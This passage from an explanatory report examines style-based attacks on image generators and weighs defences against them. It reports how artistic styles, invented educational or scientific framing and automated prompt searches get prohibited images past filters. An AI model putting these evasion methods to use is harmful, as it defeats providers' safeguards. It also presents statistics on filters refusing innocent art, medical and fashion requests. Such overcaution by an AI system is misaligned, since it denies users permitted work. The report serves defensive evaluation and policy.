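$A$, $P$ and $N$ are the three prompts in that order, and each $\Sigma$ measures how features vary together. The numerator grows with what the two pictures in the same style share. The denominator grows with what the two pictures of the same subject share, and also adjusts for how much the features vary overall. While the model generates the picture, CAPE subtracts the chosen directions from the model's features, most strongly in the areas where the style is most pronounced.

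The researchers compared CAPE with seven other methods on seven artists' styles, using three prompts and five random starts for each. CAPE changed brushwork and texture the most, and 97.5% of the requested objects remained recognisable, the highest share of any method. But it ranked only third on both CSD, a measure designed to compare artistic styles, and CLIP's measure of how closely the images matched the artist. The main comparison didn't measure damage to other artists' styles.

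CAPE also suppressed Van Gogh's style when prompts described it without naming him. A service would still have to recognise such prompts to know when to turn CAPE on. The researchers expect more difficulty with artists whose style depends on distorted figures, unusual geometry or composition, because removing those features would change what the picture shows.

One of the checks in the CAPE paper suggests that the method doesn't isolate style very well. The researchers swapped the second and third prompts, so that the method looked for what pictures of the same subject shared instead of what pictures in the same style shared. The artist's style should have survived, but suppression fell only from 2.7 to 2.6 on the paper's scale. The paper attributes this to the large overlap between style and content in the model's features.

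A service can enforce a rule about artists' names, and developers can weaken some recognisable features of a style, but the evidence doesn't show that a style has a sharp boundary a safeguard could enforce. How much weakening is enough depends on who judges the likeness, and stronger suppression is likely to change other artists' styles or the subject of the picture.

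## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

Several defences make style-based attacks less successful, but each also blocks or weakens some innocent pictures. Liu and colleagues tested a defence against ModX that gives the model a list of styles to avoid, and it stopped a little over a quarter of the attacks that had succeeded without it. Filters that check the request and the finished picture together are more promising because they can take context into account. However, the companies that use them have not published results by style and say little about how often they refuse innocent requests.

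### Negative prompts

A negative prompt lists things that should not appear in a picture. In Stable Diffusion, it replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance. If $n$ is the negative prompt, the guided estimate becomes

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, n) + w\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, n)\right]$$

The model now exaggerates the difference between its estimates for the user's prompt and the negative prompt. Suppose again that the estimate for one pixel is 0.20 with an empty prompt and 0.30 with the user's prompt, which guidance at $w = 7$ turns into 0.90. If the estimate with the negative prompt is 0.28, the guided value is only 0.28 + 7 × 0.02 = 0.42. Guidance therefore does little to amplify what the two prompts have in common.

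Liu and colleagues used the most frequent 5% of their collected style terms as negative prompts, which would be about 36 of the 717. They entered the terms in Stable Diffusion's negative prompt setting and used an equivalent command in Midjourney. For DALL·E 3 and Imagen 3, they added the terms to the end of the ordinary prompt, labelled as things to avoid. The table shows the percentage of requested images that the classifier still flagged, and how many percentage points it fell.

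| | Harmless subject: flagged | Fall | Prohibited subject: flagged | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 52% | 31 | 29% | 16 |
| Imagen 3 | 50% | 20 | 13% | 7 |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 63% | 14 | 60% | 19 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 47% | 16 | 49% | 19 |
| Average | 53% | 20 | 38% | 15 |

The test favours the defence, because the suppressed terms were the ones the attack used most. A real provider would have to guess which terms an attacker might choose, and an attacker who noticed which terms were suppressed could switch to others.

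The largest fall in success rate, on DALL·E 3 with harmless subjects, is also the hardest to interpret. DALL·E 3 received the list as ordinary text, so the extra terms may have caused its prompt filter to refuse more requests. The results for this test don't include refusal rates, so we can't tell whether DALL·E 3 made safer pictures or just refused more often.

Liu and colleagues did not measure the effect on ordinary users. Someone who wants a gloomy woodcut for a book cover would presumably get a weaker version if "gloomy" were on the list. People who run an open model on their own computers can delete the list.

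### Limits on style terms

A service could also limit the number or kinds of style terms in a prompt. With harmless subjects, Liu and colleagues' attack worked much less often when prompts used only terms for the artistic medium than when they combined all five categories. But it still succeeded more than half the time with artist names alone, so the benefit depends heavily on which categories the service allows.

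Limiting the number of style terms in a prompt sharply reduces the range of styles a user can request. A user who can choose one of 8 media, one of 6 textures, one of 6 moods and one of 8 illustrative domains has 2,304 possible style descriptions. If the service accepts only one term per prompt, 28 remain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such limits could significantly reduce the diversity and artistic quality of the pictures. An attacker could also get around them by describing a look without naming it or by uploading a reference picture.

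Another suggested defence is to classify certain genres as unsafe and have filters reject prompts that ask for them. This requires an agreed list of unsafe genres, which someone must keep updating as new ones appear. It would also stop a designer from making a legitimate horror film poster.

### Filters trained on artworks

If image filters miss harmful content in paintings because they were trained on photographs, developers can add paintings, prints and comics to the training data. Each style needs both prohibited and permitted examples. If nearly all the paintings in the training set were harmless, the filter might learn to treat brushwork as a sign of safety, which would help an attacker.

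The evidence for adding art to a filter's training data is mostly indirect. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, filters trained on web images did worse on AI-generated sexual images, and the filter trained on AI-generated images did worse on web ones. Changing the training data may therefore improve a filter on one kind of image and weaken it on another, so a developer needs to test photographs again after adding art.

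Training a filter on art also requires deciding what it should allow. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three public nudity filters on three collections of images: 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had censored, obtained through the campaign group Don't Delete Art; nudes from WikiArt; and pornography from Reddit. The table shows the share of each collection that each filter flagged.

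| | Censored contemporary art | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

The researchers considered all artistic nudity safe, so they counted every flag in the first two columns as an error. For a provider that bans nudity in any medium, those flags would be correct, and NudeNet would have missed 92% of the WikiArt nudes.

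Private Detector flagged the least art but missed more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive towards nudity in general, not better at recognising art.

All three filters flagged the contemporary works more often than the WikiArt nudes. About two-thirds of the contemporary works were photographs or photorealistic drawings, so their style may explain part of the gap. The contemporary works were also chosen because a platform had already removed them, so their flag rates are probably higher than those for contemporary nudes in general.

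Older art still caused many errors. OpenNSFW2 flagged 51% of the female nudes made before 1800, compared with 21% of those made since 2000. NudeNet flagged female nudes more often than male ones (8.3% compared with 5.5%), as did Private Detector (7.7% compared with 4.5%).

All three filters classified only 60 of the 143 contemporary works the same way, 55 as safe and 5 as unsafe. The 5 flagged works were no more explicit than the 55 that passed, but they tended to show the body near the centre with less around it. Xie and colleagues found that filters can miss nudity when the surroundings change, so a reliance on composition may partly explain both the false flags and the missed nudity.

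Riccio and colleagues got significantly better results by using CLIP to process text along with the image. A title or caption can help a filter recognise a life study, though an attacker can write a misleading caption.

### Innocent requests that generators refuse

Riccio and colleagues tested filters on finished artworks. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often image generators refuse innocent prompts that a filter might flag as dangerous. A language model wrote the prompts and removed those it judged harmful. People who checked samples of the remaining prompts from each of nine categories agreed that over 92% were innocent.

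The researchers also made harmful versions of the innocent prompts. They counted a response to a harmful version as safe if the generator refused or at least two of three AI judges rated the picture harmless.

| | Innocent prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
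| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Safer systems generally refused more harmless requests. Across the systems and kinds of content, the rank correlation between safety and these refusals was 0.898, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. But DALL·E 3 through the API was both safer and less restrictive than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro, so some of these refusals come from inaccurate filtering, which better filters could reduce.

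These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because Cheng and colleagues looked for borderline prompts and kept those that another model, Chameleon, often refused. Some refusals may also have been justified, since the AI judges rated between 5% and 11% of the results harmful, depending on the system, even though the prompts were supposed to be innocent.

The refusal rates by category suggest that artists are likely to have trouble with violent and sexual subjects. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 86.5% of the innocent prompts about violence and 97.0% of the harmful ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Imagen 3 refused 68% of the innocent prompts in the sexual category. The study didn't measure war art or medical drawings separately, but people who make them use much of the same vocabulary as these prompts.

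Refusals can also be inconsistent. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT and FLUX1.1 Pro both refused more of the innocent prompts about illegal activities than of the harmful ones. In one pair, the refused prompt asked for a scene in a video game about smuggling, and the accepted one asked for a realistic scene of the same crime.

Rewriting a refused prompt may get it accepted, but the picture may then differ from what the user wanted. After a language model rewrote the innocent prompts, refusals by DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 36.5% to 7% in the sexual category, but people judged that only 66% of the new prompts kept their original meaning. For illegal activities, refusals fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the prompts were judged to have kept their meaning.

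Complaints about newer products show that their filters make mistakes, but they are harder to turn into error rates because people who get the picture they wanted have little reason to post. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, users say that the model's filters block ordinary fashion and swimwear pictures, and one mentions a refused picture of a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle.

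### What a stricter threshold costs

Most filters give each request or picture a score and block it if the score passes a threshold. Suppose a service gets a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A moderate threshold stops 80% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the innocent ones. A stricter threshold raises those rates to 95% and 3%.

| | Moderate threshold | Stricter threshold | Increase |
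|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 800 | 950 | 150 |
| Innocent requests blocked | 4,995 | 29,970 | 24,975 |

Each additional harmful request stopped costs about 167 innocent ones:

$$\frac{24{,}975}{150} \approx 167$$

On average, the stricter threshold blocks 32 innocent requests per harmful one, but this understates how many more innocent requests are blocked for each additional harmful one caught by tightening the threshold. That number also depends on how common harmful requests are. If they made up 1% of all requests instead of 0.1%, it would fall to between 16 and 17.

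The extra refusals would affect some users more than others. Suppose they all fell on the 5% of innocent requests that involve nudes, wounds or battles. The service would then refuse an additional half of those requests, while its overall rate of wrongful refusals would still be only 3%.

At a large company, even a small increase in the share of requests wrongly blocked affects many people. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products. If each image were one request, wrongly blocking a further 2.5% would stop about 100 million images a week.

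Cheng and colleagues tested DALL·E 3 both through the API and in ChatGPT, which allows a rough real-life comparison of looser and stricter filtering. They suspect that both versions used the same filters, with stricter rules in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT version responded safely to harmful prompts 15 percentage points more often, but it also refused innocent prompts 33 points more often. With equal numbers of harmful and innocent prompts, it would refuse about 2.2 more innocent prompts for each additional safe response. In ordinary use, innocent requests far outnumber harmful ones, but few are as borderline as the test prompts.

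Kharlapenko and colleagues found that stricter thresholds worked against some attacks on their local test system. To decide whether to adopt a stricter threshold, a provider also needs to know how many harmless pictures it would block. The decision can reasonably depend on the harm, since 167 wrongful refusals may be acceptable for stopping sexual abuse material but not for stopping an image of a gruesome ship.

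### Judging the request and the picture together

A filter that can use context may avoid some of this trade-off. For some kinds of harm, it needs both the prompt and the image. Cheng and colleagues gave their AI judges both because an image that invades someone's privacy, for example, can look harmless by itself.

The filter also needs rules that mention context. In *Moderator*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe an early system for writing such rules. They first tried the form "moderate this content, in this context, unless this exception applies". One example, based on a Facebook rule, prohibited visible internal organs in pictures of dead bodies except in a medical setting.

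They dropped the exceptions because mixing permissions with prohibitions easily led to conflicts between rules. They also merged content and context into a single description, because the difference between the two was unclear. The final version combines an object, a style and an action, then adds what to do and why. A harmless rule might be:

> REMOVE [object: "lighthouse", style: "railway poster"] BECAUSE "imitates a company's advertising"

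This rule would still allow lighthouses in other styles and railway posters of other subjects. But an administrator can't directly write an exception such as "except in a medical drawing" in the language, and so has to describe the prohibited combination more narrowly.

Moderator does not inspect each request. Like concept erasure, it changes the model's weights. It asks the model for examples of the unwanted pictures, trains a copy on them and calculates how the weights changed. Wang and colleagues call this difference a task vector. For a combination of $A$ and $B$, such as lighthouses and railway posters, the new weights are

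$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + s\,(\tau_A + \tau_B - \tau_{AB})$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights, $s$ sets the strength of the edit, and each $\tau$ is a task vector. Subtracting $\tau_{AB}$ weakens the combination, while adding $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ is meant to preserve its parts. The edit would do nothing if the combination's vector were exactly the sum of the other two, so the method can remove only what is distinctive about the combination.

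In a test with 32 Stable Diffusion users, Moderator kept 65% of them from producing the prohibited content within 15 attempts. The others needed an average of 8.3 times more attempts than before. That would discourage a casual user, but the automated search by Kharlapenko and colleagues could make 2,500 attempts.

OpenAI's current approach is closer to judging each case. The safety model for Images 2.0 already checked text, uploaded images and results against written policies. For Images 2.5, OpenAI says it also analyses prompts and uploaded images together to catch malicious edits, and that it trained the safety model to reason about the intent of a prompt. In principle, this could catch a photograph and a style reference that are harmful only in combination.

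OpenAI's figures don't yet show how much this helps. Images 2.0 showed users an unsafe picture for 2.07% of sexual prompts, compared with 0.52% for Sunburst, the larger version of Images 2.5. Those percentages would match four unsafe pictures and one, respectively, in a test of 193 prompts. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the versions in unsafe pictures shown, either overall or in any category.

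These tests can't measure wrongful refusals, because every prompt was meant to produce a violation. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for Images 2.6, its current generator, so the figures for 2.5 may be out of date.

Google has published less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for Nano Banana 2, lists the kinds of content Google prohibits and mentions safety filters and red-teaming by specialists. It gives no rates for prohibited images or refusals, though it says Google is trying to reduce both kinds of error in its automated evaluations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which covers the underlying language model, reports only the change in "unjustified refusals" from the previous model, not the rate itself.

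Attackers can respond to a context-based filter by inventing a context. Cheng and colleagues' rewriting reduced wrongful refusals partly by adding an educational or scientific purpose. Mustafa and colleagues used a similar framing as an attack, and it worked in at least half of their attempts. A safer filter would use the stated purpose to interpret the image but still block images that the provider's policy forbids even for medical or artistic purposes.

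### A regression test for styles

Any of these defences can stop working when a developer changes the generator, a filter or the software that rewrites prompts. A regression test repeats the same checks after every change to see whether anything has got worse. Google already does this for picture quality, using popular requests from earlier models, and has an automated rating for the variety of non-photographic styles. A safety test could work the same way but would need to include rare styles as well as popular ones.

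The developer would start with three fixed lists of subjects: plainly harmless ones, prohibited ones, and innocent ones that a filter might confuse with violations, such as a life-drawing class or a field hospital. Each subject would appear both without a style description and in a range of styles chosen for pairwise coverage. The developer would keep some styles secret from the team that trains the filters, because the team could otherwise improve the score by training them to handle only the styles it knew.

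For each attempt, the software would record whether the prompt filter refused it, whether the image filter blocked the result and what the user saw. It would also keep the blocked images, under restricted access, so that people could check whether each block was correct. The two main results would be the share of attempts in which the user saw a violation and the share of innocent requests that failed.

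People would check the automated judge separately on samples of photographs, paintings and comics. If the developer replaced the judge, the new one would have to score the old pictures too, because otherwise a change in the judge could look like a change in the generator.

Using the same prompts each time also makes small changes easier to detect. OpenAI compares its models with McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two versions had different outcomes. Suppose an old version fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and a new one on 29. If they have 17 failures in common, 3 prompts improved and 12 became worse. If improvement and deterioration were equally likely, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

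$$2 \times \frac{1 + 15 + 105 + 455}{2^{15}} \approx 0.035$$

The numbers in the top line count the ways to choose 0, 1, 2 or 3 prompts out of 15. A result of 0.035 is reasonable evidence that the new version is worse. Comparing 20 failures with 29 as if they came from unrelated prompts would give about 0.19, which is weak evidence.

Testing many styles separately creates false alarms. With 64 style descriptions and a 5% significance threshold for each, about three would appear to have changed even if none had. OpenAI's published comparisons don't adjust for this. A developer could retest the flagged styles on new images before deciding whether to delay a release.

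The fixed list will also become less informative over time. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that companies often block prompts that used to work, so a generator can pass an old test and still be vulnerable to new attacks. Developers can add styles from incident reports and outside red-teaming, but they also need to keep the original list, because scores from different lists can't be compared directly.
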